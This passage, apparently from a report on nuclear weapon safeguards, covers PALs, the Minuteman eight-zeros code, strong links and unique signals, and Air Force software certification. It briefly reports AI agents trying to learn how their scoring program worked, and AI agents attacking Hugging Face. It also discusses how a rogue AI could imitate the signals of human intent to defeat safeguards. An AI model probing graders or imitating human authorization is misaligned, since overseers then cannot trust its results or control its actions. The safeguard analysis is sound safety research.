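In March 1963 the US National Security Council gave the program the highest national priority (*Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963). Installation still fell far behind Wiesner's date of August 1964. Bellovin reports that some American weapons in Greece or Turkey had no locks as late as 1974. That year, one country's army and air force apparently confronted each other over American nuclear weapons. The situation was similar to the one that had alarmed the congressional visitors more than a decade earlier.

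In 1981, half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had proposed as an interim measure for weapons that were hard to refit. A mechanical lock is better than none, but the continued use of these locks shows how long a stopgap can stay in service after the urgency has passed.

Submarine missiles were the last to get a code-based control, which they had by 1997, some 35 years after Kennedy's Memorandum 160. The memorandum never applied to them, and there were reasons to treat them differently. A submarine on patrol is hard for an enemy or a mutinous ally to seize, and it is also hard to reach by radio. Bellovin notes that one method of signaling to submerged submarines carried about one bit a minute. A random 12-digit code amounts to about 40 bits, so the code alone would have taken around 40 minutes to arrive that way. Submarines have faster channels, but a crew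 may be unable to count on them after a nuclear attack. If the code did not get through, the missiles meant to survive a surprise attack would have been useless.

Bellovin reserves the term "PAL" for a lock inside the weapon's own protective barrier. Official usage is looser and covers devices that block launching as well as arming. The distinction matters because a lock on the launching equipment protects the missile but not a warhead that someone has removed from it. By Bellovin's definition, the submarines got launch locks rather than PALs in 1997, and the Minuteman missiles also had launch locks.

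### Eight zeros

The United States has kept Minuteman long-range missiles in underground silos since 1962. In August 1963, the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed the decision on whether to fit them with code locks until a feasibility report was ready. The United States later installed the locks, but whether they had any effect is disputed.

Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later became a well-known critic of nuclear command arrangements. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) wrote that SAC had set the locks to 00000000 and that every crew knew it. Crews followed a launch checklist that required them to check that no other digit had been accidentally dialed in. SAC worried much less about an unauthorized launch, he wrote, than about a lock interfering with a genuine order. Robert McNamara, the defense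 secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, believed he had personally seen to the locks. When Blair told him about the zeros, he replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged."

Ten years later the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether this was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports the answer, which Foreign Policy had seen. The military told Congress that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable a MM ICBM" (a Minuteman missile).

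Blair (2015) responded by citing the unclassified crew manual in force in June 1973, which shows a panel with eight thumbwheels and includes an instruction to keep them at 00000000 "under normal conditions." In Blair's account, the launch checklist in the same manual has no step for entering a code, which suggests that crews would not have entered a different one in wartime. The crew turned a switch, and the panel passed on whatever the thumbwheels showed. The revised manual of March 1978 adds a step in which a crew member inserts an unlock code before turning the switch.

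The strongest evidence comes from SAC's own official history for 1977, which Blair quotes. It describes a program called Rivet Save, through which SAC planned to end each launch center's "independent launch capability" by "removing the launch enable code from the LCC," the launch control center. Crews would then receive the code only as part of a genuine launch order. The code must therefore have been in the launch centers before the program.

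That passage shows that the crews had everything they needed to open the lock until 1977, which is what matters for security, whatever the digits were. The claim that the working code was eight zeros has somewhat weaker support, since it depends on the missing checklist step and on the memory of Blair, who says that thousands of former crew members could confirm it. It is still much better supported than the denial, which did not explain the older manual. The denial could also be true in a narrow sense, because no crew ever enabled a Minuteman for a wartime launch with any code. Bellovin, who thought Blair had confused PALs with launch locks, was "not particularly surprised" by the zeros, given how much the Pentagon feared a malfunction.

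Even with the code set to zeros, launching a missile took two officers with separate keys. But the lock added no barrier against the officers themselves, or against attackers who had captured a launch center and its crew. In an oral history for the National Park Service, Blair recalled that a crew could go from receiving an order to firing in 60 seconds. In an organization that took pride in such speed, dialing eight digits from a message may have looked like a serious delay.

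Accounts also differ on why SAC changed the system in 1977. Blair published an article that year about terrorists seizing launch centers, and in his 2004 column he mentions the activation of the locks straight afterward. Bellovin credits him with blowing the whistle. But the SAC history supports a more mundane explanation, which Blair himself gave in 2015. SAC wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. This would leave officers more tired, so SAC decided to let one sleep during a shift, which meant relaxing the two-person rule. An effective code lock compensated for the change. As in Germany, the service accepted the restraint when it allowed the service to do something it wanted.

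### Britain's reliance on officers

Britain considered the same tradeoff and decided against PALs. Rear Admiral John Gower (2019) writes in *United Kingdom* that the British system has none, "either physical or electronic." Gower commanded two submarines and later oversaw nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, and he limited himself to public information.

His explanation is a policy called last resort. Britain is small, and one heavy attack could kill the prime minister, any deputies and everyone else able to send an order. Each new prime minister therefore writes a letter to the captain of every missile submarine, to be opened only if that happens. Because nobody else knows what the letter says, an enemy can't rule out retaliation and has less reason to attack. The policy would fail if a submarine needed a code from London, because there might be nobody left to send it, so each submarine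 sails with all the information it needs to launch.

Britain relies on procedures and people instead of a code. Two operators handle a firing order at every stage after it leaves the prime minister. On the submarine, two officers other than the captain decode and authenticate it, using separate sets of cryptographic material. The captain may open the prime minister's letter only after a long series of checks that the country has been destroyed. According to Anderson's chapter, the officers also control the safes holding the material needed to arm the missiles. In peacetime the missiles have no targets loaded and are at several days' notice to fire, which gives some protection against a hasty mistake.

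Safeguards like these depend on people performing the checks. If five people inspect something and each misses a given error 1 time in 10, all five should miss it only 1 time in 100,000, provided they work independently. Anderson's chapter compares this calculation with a 2007 incident in which American airmen mistakenly loaded six missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a bomber and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Storage handlers, ground crew, a control center and the navigator each had a chance to catch the mistake, but none did, and the Air Force lost track of the warheads for 36 hours. The checks failed partly because the people responsible relied on each other, whereas a mechanical lock works equally well whether or not there are other locks.

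Britain's choice not to put such locks on its submarines' weapons is easier to defend than it first appears. The American program began because weapons were scattered across other countries with a sentry beside them, a problem that does not arise on a submarine nobody can find. Britain did face that problem on its own soil from 1958 to 1963, when the Royal Air Force operated American Thor missiles under a dual-key arrangement that prevented either country from firing them alone. The problem may now return. Policy Exchange's *Resolution Tempered With Restraint* (2026) describes the government's plan to buy 12 F-35A fighters and equip them with nuclear bombs under American control. Those bombs would presumably have American locks.

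### Why organizations resist

*Guarding the guardians*, by the political scientist Peter Feaver, follows American custody of nuclear weapons from 1945 onward and treats it as a question of civilian control over the military. Feaver distinguishes delegative control, in which officers are physically able to use the weapons and civilians rely on them to wait for orders, from assertive control, in which civilians withhold that ability until the last moment. A PAL with a closely held code moves an arsenal from delegative toward assertive control.

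The officers need not have been reckless to oppose the locks. A missile crew trains for one order and knows that failing to carry it out would be the worst possible failure. Everyone notices when a lock jams in an exercise, but crews rarely see the benefit of a working lock, because the unauthorized use it prevents would probably not have happened anyway. Officers also lose independence to politicians they may regard as amateurs. An organization in this position has good reasons to accept the locks as ordered and then make sure they never get in its way. That is a fair description of what happened with the Minuteman panel and its eight thumbwheels.

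The explanation has limits. Civilians do not always want assertive control. Eisenhower gave commanders authority in advance, and British prime ministers of both parties have kept a system in which a submarine's crew needs nothing from them to launch. The reliability argument also had merit, since a lock that depends on a message can leave a weapon unusable if the message does not arrive. Military resistance also varied. The army dropped its objections when locks allowed it to move weapons forward, and SAC took the code out of its launch centers when this let it employ fewer people. For designers of military AI safeguards, these two cases suggest that commanders are more likely to leave a safeguard switched on if it lets them use a system they would otherwise have to keep in storage.

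When a safeguard doesn't benefit its users, someone outside the organization has to check that it works, and civilians have done this only occasionally. Pressure from Congress helped create the locks. But when the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) heard Feaver and two other witnesses on the authority to use nuclear weapons, its chairman noted that neither chamber's foreign affairs committee had met on the subject since 1976. By Blair's account, McNamara continued to believe for decades that the Minuteman locks worked. He could have learned otherwise without technical expertise or secret documents, because the 1973 crew manual was unclassified and its launch checklist had no step for entering a code.

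## Strong links and the unique signal: devices that wait for human intent

A PAL stops people who lack its code from using a weapon, but a burning aircraft can send stray current through the weapon's wiring when nobody is trying to use it. To guard against accidents like this, American engineers developed separate devices that isolate the firing electronics until the devices receive a signal that should come only from a deliberate human act.

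### From plugs to switches

The first nuclear weapons were safe from accidents mainly because someone still had to finish assembling them. Donnell (2011) writes in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that a green plug kept the circuits of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs safe after assembly. A red plug replaced it before release and completed the circuits. With later bombs, crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and often inserted it on the way to the target. When a bomber carrying one of these weapons crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, there was no danger of a nuclear explosion because the capsule was not in the bomb, according to Plummer and Greenwood (1998) in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*.

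Last-minute assembly took too long for a force that expected a surprise attack, so weapons were kept ready to use at all times, and electrical switches replaced the plugs. Most of the switches ran on the aircraft's ordinary 28-volt power, which damaged wiring could also deliver.

Engineers had assumed that an accident would disable the weapon. They expected a fire to melt the solder and break the circuit, or a short circuit to leave the bomb a dud. In Plummer and Greenwood's words, they were relying on "charred insulation or melted solder" for safety. They had no technical basis for these assumptions, and tests showed that burned wiring and circuit boards behave unpredictably.

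In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell out. One came down under its parachute with little damage, and the other broke apart when it hit the ground. A bomb that falls from a disintegrating aircraft goes through much the same motions as one that a crew drops on purpose, so sensors that detect the fall cannot establish on their own whether anyone intended it.

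Donnell counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused even a partial nuclear explosion. That record is encouraging but too short to prove much. If each accident had a 5 percent chance of causing a nuclear explosion, there would still be about a 1 in 5 chance that none of the 32 did.

### The exclusion zone and its two links

Since the early 1970s, designers have put the parts needed for a nuclear detonation behind a barrier that keeps out electricity and other energy. The space inside is called the exclusion zone, or the "exclusion region" in Sandia's papers. A complete barrier would also prevent intentional use, so the barrier includes a strong link, a rugged mechanical switch that lets energy through only after it receives the right signal.

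A hot enough fire will eventually destroy the barrier and the strong link. The weak link is a part the weapon needs in order to explode, and designers make sure it fails permanently before the barrier does. It is often the capacitor that stores electricity for the detonators. Its materials melt at a fairly low temperature, so a jet-fuel fire ruins the capacitor while the strong link still works. Ideally the two links sit side by side and heat up together, though first-generation designs did not always achieve this.

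This design gives up the "always" requirement only in abnormal environments, which Donnell defines as those in which a weapon may lose some of its reliability but must stay safe. Nobody needs a bomb to work, for example, after it has been through a crash.

*Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment* (Cooper, 2002) traces the one-in-a-million limit for accidents to a 1968 agreement. Sandia's engineers decided that no single device could achieve it, so they used two safety subsystems, each with its own strong link and signal, and aimed for each to have a failure probability significantly below 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two probabilities gives one in a million only if the subsystems fail independently, so designers generally use two different mechanisms and two unrelated signals. The improvements reached the arsenal slowly, and in 1998 the oldest American weapons still had no strong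 links that required a unique signal.

### A signal that accidents are unlikely to produce

Sandia calls the strong link's signal the unique signal. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1992) describes it as a sequence of 24 events, each either an A or a B. A receiver in the strong link compares the events, one at a time, with a pattern that is typically cut into steel teeth. Each correct event moves the mechanism forward one step. A single wrong event locks it, and no further signal can move it.

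Bellovin calls this a 24-bit signal, which gives the right number of possibilities. Sandia's engineers prefer "event" to "bit" because an A or a B can take many physical forms, such as a long or short electrical pulse, a push or pull on a cable, or an entire digital message.

There are 2^24 possible sequences, so a source that produces As and Bs at random has a 1 in 16,777,216 chance of matching the pattern on any one try. The lock-up allows it only one try. Half of all random sequences fail at the first event, and only about 1 in 1,000 gets past the tenth.

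Repeated tries would make an accidental match much more likely. Spray and Cooper assumed that an electrical fault might persist for 30 days. A fault that sent a new random sequence every second for that long would make about 2.6 million tries and have about a 14 percent chance of a match. One early strong link had to be resettable for operational reasons, and Sandia gave it a signal of 47 events.

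Real accidents aren't random, however. Spray and Cooper consider a pattern of 23 As followed by a B. A fault that produced an A 23 times out of 24 would match it about 1 time in 64. If the pattern has equal numbers of As and Bs, a fault that favors either letter becomes less likely to match it. But simple alternation also has equal numbers, and a loose live wire swinging between two contacts might reproduce it exactly. Designers therefore also balance the four possible pairs (AA, AB, BA and BB) and reject patterns with long runs, symmetry or repetition.

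| Source of the events | 23 As, then a B | A and B alternating | Balanced and irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, A and B equally likely | 1 in 16,777,216 | 1 in 16,777,216 | 1 in 16,777,216 |
| Produces A 23 times in 24 | about 1 in 64 | about 1 in 60 quadrillion | about 1 in 60 quadrillion |
| Alternates, starting with A | none | certain | none |
| Knows the pattern and can send it | certain | certain | certain |

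Cooper warns that even for a well-designed pattern, the true chance of producing it by accident "cannot be estimated as low as" the random figure, because faults may follow regularities that nobody foresaw. Spray and Cooper allowed for this by choosing a signal with a wide safety margin. Even if an accidental match were 1,000 times more likely than the random figure, the chance would be about 1 in 17,000, which is below the 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 they wanted from each subsystem.

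Of nearly 17 million possible patterns, only several dozen pass the first screening tests, and fewer than two dozen differ enough from one another for use in the arsenal. Some of the screening relies on informal judgment, and experienced staff can reject a pattern simply because it makes them uncomfortable.

### Why the pattern need not be secret

The patterns are usually fixed and unclassified. Keeping them secret would not make a fire or a lightning strike any less likely to produce them.

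Bellovin describes the unique signal's equipment as "a safety system, not a security system." As the last row of the table shows, a party that knows the pattern and can send it to the strong link succeeds at once. The lock-up doesn't stop them because there are no wrong events to trigger it.

A PAL provides security because its code is secret and an adversary has to guess it. The unique signal isn't secret, so guards, screened staff and the PAL have to keep adversaries from reaching the point where they could send it. This difference has little to do with the number of possibilities, since a 24-event signal has more of them than a 6-digit PAL code. The lock-up principle may not distinguish the two either, because Bellovin found some evidence that PALs also use it.

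Spray and Cooper make the same distinction for a smaller safeguard, the seal on the crew's console that reveals whether anyone has operated the controls. They write that it is aimed at the "friendly fiddler", not a determined adversary.

### Carrying the signal without storing it

Cables and, in newer aircraft, computers connect the crew to the strong link. Nobody can predict how this equipment would behave in a crash, and the equipment changes with every upgrade. Sandia therefore made safety depend as little as possible on its behavior. The equipment may pass events along, but it has to send each one separately, treat them all alike and hold no information about the correct pattern. If it stored the pattern, a single fault could release the whole signal, and an accident would need one coincidence instead of 24.

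Cooper explains the point with an analogy from his colleague Stan Spray. Suppose hearing the word "Albuquerque" on the telephone triggers some critical action, and telephone lines sometimes get crossed. If the whole word can arrive in one call, a stranger's chat about the city could trigger the action. If each of the 11 letters has to arrive in a separate call, the lines would have to get crossed 11 times, and deliver the right letter each time, to trigger it accidentally.

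Sandia National Laboratories' *Dependence effects in unique signal transmission* (1988) recommended sending the signal's events separately, although digital equipment made it tempting to put them all in one message. In September 1989, three Sandia directors made this the laboratory's formal position, with one event per message. To find hidden copies of the pattern, Spray and Cooper suggest asking which components between the crew's input device and the strong link would have to change if the pattern did. Any such component contains information about the pattern. They also advise against using the real signal in routine tests and training, because complex equipment might record it and still have it when a live weapon is connected.

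The rule is not absolute. Some aircraft bombs store the signal in memory until after release, so that a crew that abandons its mission can erase it and bring the weapon home in a safe state. Sandia tolerated this, but the memory then needs the same care as other safety-critical parts. In *Communication techniques for safely transmitting and verifying unique signals*, Cooper warned that improper use of such arrangements could create "a false sense of complacency."

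The ban on generating the signal applies fully only to the signal that represents human intent. In many weapons, one of the two strong links responds to the weapon's flight, and equipment beyond the crew's control panel generates or releases that link's signal when sensors detect the expected motion. By the early 1980s, Sandia's goal was for people to initiate both signals.

### The trouble with keyboards

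Sandia's objection to keyboards follows from the same rule. Spray and Cooper consider having an operator type 24 As and Bs too unreliable to be practical. Designers who used keyboards therefore had the operator enter a short code, which electronics expanded into the full signal.

For the 47-event signal, the short code was eight characters long. Even if each character could take any of 16 values, there would be about 4.3 billion codes, compared with 141 trillion sequences of 47 events. If all the possibilities are equally likely, an accidental match becomes about 33,000 times more likely. The electronics that expand the code also contain part of the pattern's structure, so they screen out many of the wrong sequences that would have locked the strong link. Spray and Cooper conclude that designers should avoid keyboards, although they acknowledge that some aircraft used them.

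They recommend storing the entire pattern on a separate object, such as a memory key, a tape cassette or a card. The operator inserts it into a reader only when the weapon is about to be used. Until then, the console holds no copy of the signal that an accident could release.

### Software that can imitate intent

These precautions assume that nothing is trying to open the strong link. An AI system that controlled the equipment between the crew and the weapon could violate that assumption. The receiver can check the order of the events but not whether a person caused them, so a program able to imitate every digital sign of human intent would defeat a design that guards only against accidents. Doubling the signal to 48 events would make a random match almost 17 million times less likely, but it wouldn't hinder a program that had the pattern.

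Sandia's recent work on software has the same limit. *Command Interleaving for Environment Induced Fault Mitigation in High Consequence Embedded Software* (Williams, 2026) considers actions that a computer must take at most once and only with human authorization, such as opening the outer door of a space station's airlock. The computer must receive an authorization, sensor readings showing that conditions are right, and a final command. These messages carry data that the hardware needs to act, and the system never stores the authorization. If radiation or damage makes the processor jump ahead to the final instruction, the hardware lacks that data and does not act.

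Williams argues that this protects against any two such faults, but says it does not prevent cyberattacks or the misuse of trusted channels. A secret authorization kept out of the computer, as with a PAL, could also hinder a rogue program.

One defense is to require a physical action that no software can perform. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, shows why a barrier outside the software matters, although its software was defective rather than attacked. Its manufacturer had removed the hardware interlocks used in earlier models and relied on software instead, and the machine gave six patients severe overdoses. Huffman (2019), in *Safety Threats from Electronic Products*, notes that the older Therac-20 had the same software defects, but its hardware safety devices prevented overdoses.

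A physical action restores the protection only if it changes something physical on the mandatory path. Swapping the green plug for the red one completed a circuit, which no program could have done. Inserting a memory key only starts a digital transmission, which software farther along the line might be able to imitate. Requiring a physical action also protects the weapon only until someone performs it, and software can still mislead that person.

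Physical actions also take time and require someone to be present, which is why the armed forces moved away from assembling bombs by hand. Hardware-based permission checks for AI would face the same constraint. A technician can pull a pin from a drone before takeoff, but nobody is beside it when it finds a target hours later.

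## How nuclear weapon software is checked before it is trusted

A plug or a hand-turned switch can block software at one point on the path to a detonation, but computers do much of the work before and after that point. On a modern bomber or missile, they carry the crew's commands, store the target's location and report the weapon's condition. The US Air Force therefore has people outside the development team examine the most sensitive software before it goes into service. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), a public 60-page manual also known as DAFMAN 91-119, sets out the rules. The service last amended it in August 2022.

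The manual defines software broadly, to include ordinary programs, scripts, configuration files, data files and the logic loaded into programmable chips. The National Security Agency and the Department of Energy themselves certify the software they supply. The Air Force accepts their certification only if its own conditions match theirs exactly, including the processor's clock rate and the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions.

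### The four safety standards

The manual's requirements derive from four standards that every American nuclear weapon system has to meet. As the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Standards, Policy, and Criteria* (1996) words them, there must be "positive measures" to:

1. prevent a weapon from producing a nuclear explosion if it is in an accident or a crew jettisons it
2. prevent anyone from deliberately prearming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon without proper orders
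3. prevent those same steps from happening inadvertently, in normal conditions or credible abnormal ones
4. ensure that weapons are adequately secure.

Strong links mainly serve the standards on accidents and inadvertent use, and PALs serve the one on deliberate use. None of the four standards mentioned computers until December 2024, when the Department of Defense's *DoDI 3150.02* (2024) rewrote the security standard to cover unauthorized access and unauthorized actions "by physical or digital means." According to the department's announcement, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The Air Force manual predates the revision and still has the old wording.

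### Critical signals

The manual sorts software by its effect on critical signals, which are actions or messages that deliberately help to ready a nuclear weapon for use or to make it safe again. The seven kinds are authorization, prearming, launch, release, arming, navigation validation and the safing command. Authorization is the entry of a PAL code or something similar. Prearming is a first, reversible consent at the start of a nuclear mission. Navigation validation confirms the target's location and protects the targeting data. The safing command returns the weapon to a state in which it cannot detonate.

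Every critical signal must begin with an authorized person's action. The office in charge of a weapon must trace each signal from that action to its final effect, listing every component on the mandatory path and anything else that touches the signal. It must also describe what each component could do to the signal and what protects the signal from that component.

Many components on the map turn out to be harmless. A component has an impact on a signal only if it was designed to interpret the signal, or if it could alter the signal in a way that sets off the wrong function or keeps the weapon from returning to a safe state. For example, the Air Force does not count a converter that changes a prearming signal's digital format as having an impact if the signal is encrypted and the converter can't interpret it. Sandia reasoned similarly when it wanted the equipment between the crew and the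 strong link to hold no information about the unique signal's pattern. Software that has an impact, or that could block a safing command, is "nuclear critical software."

The software that planners use to prepare an aircraft's mission needs no nuclear safety certification. According to the manual, this is because human intent enters when an operator puts the targeting data into the weapon system, so the operator is the check on whatever the software proposed. This reasoning is sensible for software that only does calculations a person can verify, but it would be much weaker for an AI system that recommended targets on grounds the operator had no time to examine.

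Critical software must meet many design rules. It may send the final, irreversible launch or release signal only after two distinct human actions that nobody could perform by accident, but one action must be enough to cancel. Safing commands take priority over all other messages. The code may not contain the prearming unique signal in a directly usable form, and it must overwrite any copy after sending it. The system must assume a program failed to load until it receives confirmation that it loaded.

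If the software fails to pass on a crew's order, the manual classes this as a reliability problem and generally not a safety problem. Safety is at stake when the software fails to pass on the withdrawal of an order. One suggested design adds a small separate device that shuts off the critical functions if it stops receiving a regular "keep alive" message from the main computer. The device is simple enough to examine thoroughly, so less depends on the main computer being reliable.

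The manual also states that none of its requirements will reduce a weapon's reliability. This is hard to accept, because critical software must stop all critical signals when it detects a fault it cannot recover from. Fault detectors are sometimes wrong, and a false alarm at the wrong moment would stop a valid order. The loss of reliability may be small and well worth accepting, but it is part of the familiar trade between ensuring that a weapon "always" works when ordered and "never" works otherwise.

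### Three kinds of check

The Air Force Safety Center decides which of three checks a piece of software needs:

| | Cross-check analysis | Technical evaluation | Regression testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software it covers | Starts, alters or validates a critical signal, or shares memory with software that affects one | Carries critical signals or targeting data, supplies navigation data, or tests weapon parts | Has changed, and connects to critical software without normally affecting critical signals |
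| Who does it | An independent organization | An independent organization | Usually the developer |
| What they look for | Errors, unwanted functions and sabotage | Errors | Side effects of the change |

The Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis and the Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation have a lot in common, including most of the rules on independence. The main difference is that the technical evaluation assumes any defects are honest mistakes, while the cross-check analysis also looks for defects inserted on purpose.

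Software that shares memory with a critical program gets the strictest check, even if its own job is trivial, because it might interfere with that program. This gives designers a practical reason to follow Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to keep protection mechanisms small. When designers move a feature out of the critical program's memory, outsiders no longer have to examine it line by line, which saves the weapons project time and money.

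### The cross-check analysis

The U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1822A(USAF)* states that the cross-check analysis is meant to ensure that a program "cannot perform in any way that could contribute to a nuclear safety violation." Ordinary testing checks whether software meets its specification. Here the reviewers must also establish that a program performs its authorized functions when authorized "and nothing else," as the Department of the Air Force puts it.

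The reviewers must be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. They must work for a different company or, if both groups are in government, share no manager below the head of a major command or agency. A developer may not take a former reviewer onto its team for three years, or for one full release cycle if that is longer. Reviewers sign nondisclosure agreements covering their methods and, wherever possible, get their compilers and other tools from the original suppliers rather than the developer.

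The reviewers also write their own tests for sabotage and keep them secret. When they find a fault, their report should not let the developer work out which procedure found it. This secrecy makes it harder for a developer to write software that passes the tests but does something else the rest of the time. (In July 2026, OpenAI's agents tried hard to find out how their scoring program worked.) If a fault looks like deliberate sabotage, the reviewers report it both directly to the Safety Center and through the office that runs the weapon program.

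Reviewers do most of their work by reading the source code. They may also use design documents and models but may not rely on them alone. The code must be easy to understand and audit, even if another program generated it. It may not contain unused code, which could hide a function nobody asked for, and the preferred way to prove that it has none is to run tests until every statement has executed at least once. Developers can't use commercial or open-source software unless the source code is available and they have reviewed it fully, although separate rules apply to mature commercial operating systems.

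At the end, the reviewers rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result, bit for bit, with what the developer delivered. Without this step, they might approve one program while the Air Force installed another. The final checks have to run on hardware equivalent to the operational system's, or on a simulation shown to be just as good.

### When the software changes

The 1996 Defense Department standards required recertification after any significant modification to equipment. The Air Force is stricter about software. Any change to nuclear critical software sends it back into the certification process, and if the software needs another cross-check analysis, reviewers must look at every component that connects to the changed part. Even rebuilding critical software from unchanged source code requires regression tests and evidence that the new copy matches the old one. The Safety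 Center may reject a release with known safety defects that the developer promises to fix later. However, a program office that cannot meet a requirement can apply for a deviation.

Commercial companies now update their software weekly or even daily and rely on automated tests to catch mistakes. The Department of the Air Force forbids this for nuclear critical software because it would bypass the independent reviewers, but allows it for the rest of a weapon system's software under strict conditions. Data may flow only out of the critical software, over a one-way physical connection. The frequently updated software may not request status reports from the critical software and can only wait to receive them. It must not be able to decrypt critical signals. Automated regression tests run on every release. If enough changes accumulate in the surrounding software, the Safety Center can order a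 new cross-check of the critical software, even if the critical software itself hasn't changed.

The Air Force has been trying to replace the manual. Segura, in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*, reports that more than 80 experts from the service, other agencies and industry spent three days rewriting it. According to a captioned photograph in the Air Force Safety Center's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), the session took place in June 2025 and publication was due later that year. In July 2026 the official site was still distributing the 2020 edition with the 2022 amendments, and no newer edition appears to have come out since. The current edition does not mention machine learning. Segura gives emerging technology and cyber requirements as reasons for the rewrite but does not mention AI.

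The delay matters because the Air Force is writing a lot of new nuclear software for Sentinel, the missile that will replace Minuteman. Sentinel's development began in 2020, but GAO reported in February 2026 that the Air Force and its contractor had not yet settled the software's design or the measures they would use to track its progress. Sentinel's engineers may have to make basic choices before they know what the new edition requires.

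### Looking for a way to launch without permission

The cross-check analysis concentrates on software. The unauthorized launch analysis is broader and covers the missile or bomb, the aircraft or launch site, the control equipment and the support equipment together. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996), a chapter of manual 3150.2-M, defines an unauthorized launch as the deliberate launch or release of a nuclear weapon before the execution of an emergency war order. The definition excludes a crew jettisoning a bomb.

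Analysts normally begin as soon as the design is detailed enough to study. They look for vulnerabilities in the design and in how crews operate it, especially ways people might get around the safeguards. A military safety group uses their report to judge whether the system meets the standard on deliberate use, and may recommend changes to equipment or procedures. Access is on a strict need-to-know basis. The analysts update their work as the weapon changes, and someone must confirm that their work is current before each required safety study.

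A companion study of inadvertent launches usually starts from a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back through the combinations of failures that could cause it, and may attach probabilities to them. The unauthorized launch analysis can be purely qualitative. That is reasonable because nobody has good statistics on how often launch officers commit treason, but it makes the result a judgment. According to the chapter, analysts cannot eliminate the chance of either kind of launch, and the aim is to make it as small as possible.

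A misaligned AI fits neither study well, because one covers deliberate acts by people and the other covers human error and broken components. It doesn't fit the split between safety and security well either. Analysts could presumably extend either study's method to include it. The Department of Defense has since replaced the 1996 manual with *DoDM 3150.02* (2014), which it last changed in 2021, before AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face existed.

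### Sabotage before delivery

Even a perfect review of finished software does not help if someone has tampered with a component at the factory. The Department of Energy runs a program, Nuclear Enterprise Assurance, to counter this threat. In an April 2026 primer, the department's weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), described the program as a way to prevent, detect or mitigate threats to nuclear weapons and to whatever the agency needs to build and maintain them. The program covers a weapon from its first design to its retirement.

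The primer adds a ten-year strategy for cyber risks in the machinery that designs, makes and tests weapon components, and in the information technology inside the weapon that its core functions depend on. Many American weapons date from the 1970s and 1980s and contain little digital technology, which has protected them from some of these risks. They are losing that protection as modernization replaces their old parts.

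The primer describes sabotage and subversion as malicious activities meant to degrade or disrupt a weapon's reliability and performance, which suggests a concern with weapons that fail when the president needs them. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), an order approved in August, is broader. It covers both "deliberate unauthorized use" and "denial of authorized use," so it applies to sabotage aimed at either half of the always/never requirement. A companion order, the department's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), makes the department and the military jointly responsible for surety so that each brings its own judgment. There is no public information on how well these measures work.

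### More states than anyone can test

All of these procedures face the problem that Dijkstra illustrated with his sealed adding box. The Department of the Air Force does accept exhaustive testing in one case. Some memory chips move data internally to spread wear, which undermines confidence in earlier checks. The manual bans this wherever the data could affect critical signals, unless the developer tests the software that tracks the data against every possible combination of addresses. Such testing is feasible only because that software does one narrow job.

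Testing a sample gives limited assurance. If a program passes *n* randomly chosen trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After a hundred clean trials, the failure rate could still be about 3 percent, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials. These figures also assume that failures turn up at random, whereas a saboteur would choose a trigger that testers were very unlikely to try.

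This is why the cross-check analysis relies so heavily on reading code and keeping it simple. A reader can reason about all the inputs to a ten-line function at once, which no number of tests can match. In formal verification, a computer checks the reasoning, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later tried this on a drone. But the Air Force manual also says that running the software is more likely than inspection to expose odd behavior in complex systems, where readers lose track. Physical conditions add even more combinations. The 1996 Defense Department manual acknowledged that nobody had extensively tested the combined effects of several abnormal environments, such as a crash followed by a fire.

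### Secret figures for reliability

Whole weapon systems also go through flight tests and exercises, and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which plans nuclear operations, turns the results into reliability figures. The Nautilus Institute obtained STRATCOM's June 2020 instruction on these tests under the Freedom of Information Act. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) argues that the method may give commanders false confidence.

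STRATCOM distinguishes weapon system reliability from the reliability of command and control procedures. The first is the probability that a warhead detonates where it should, ignoring enemy action. The second is the probability that a crew receives a valid launch message and completes every step needed to commit the weapon in time, including the PAL steps. The military services must estimate and report both, but calculations of expected damage use only the first. In Hayes's example, a missile has a reliability of 0.90 and its crew has a 0.85 chance of receiving the order and acting on it. The chance that the whole sequence works is 0.90 × 0.85, or about 0.77, but the damage calculation would still use 0.90.

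Hayes made those numbers up because the real ones are secret. The number of tests and the level of confidence that STRATCOM requires are also secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the gap is large or trivial. A few standards are public. STRATCOM rates the radio link between its airborne command posts and the missile silos as fully satisfactory at 99 percent connectivity and unacceptable below 96 percent. Those figures are measured in peacetime, and Hayes cites a 1987 argument by Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, that no single probability could describe communications during a nuclear attack, when aircraft move out of range, generators run out of fuel and explosions disturb the atmosphere.

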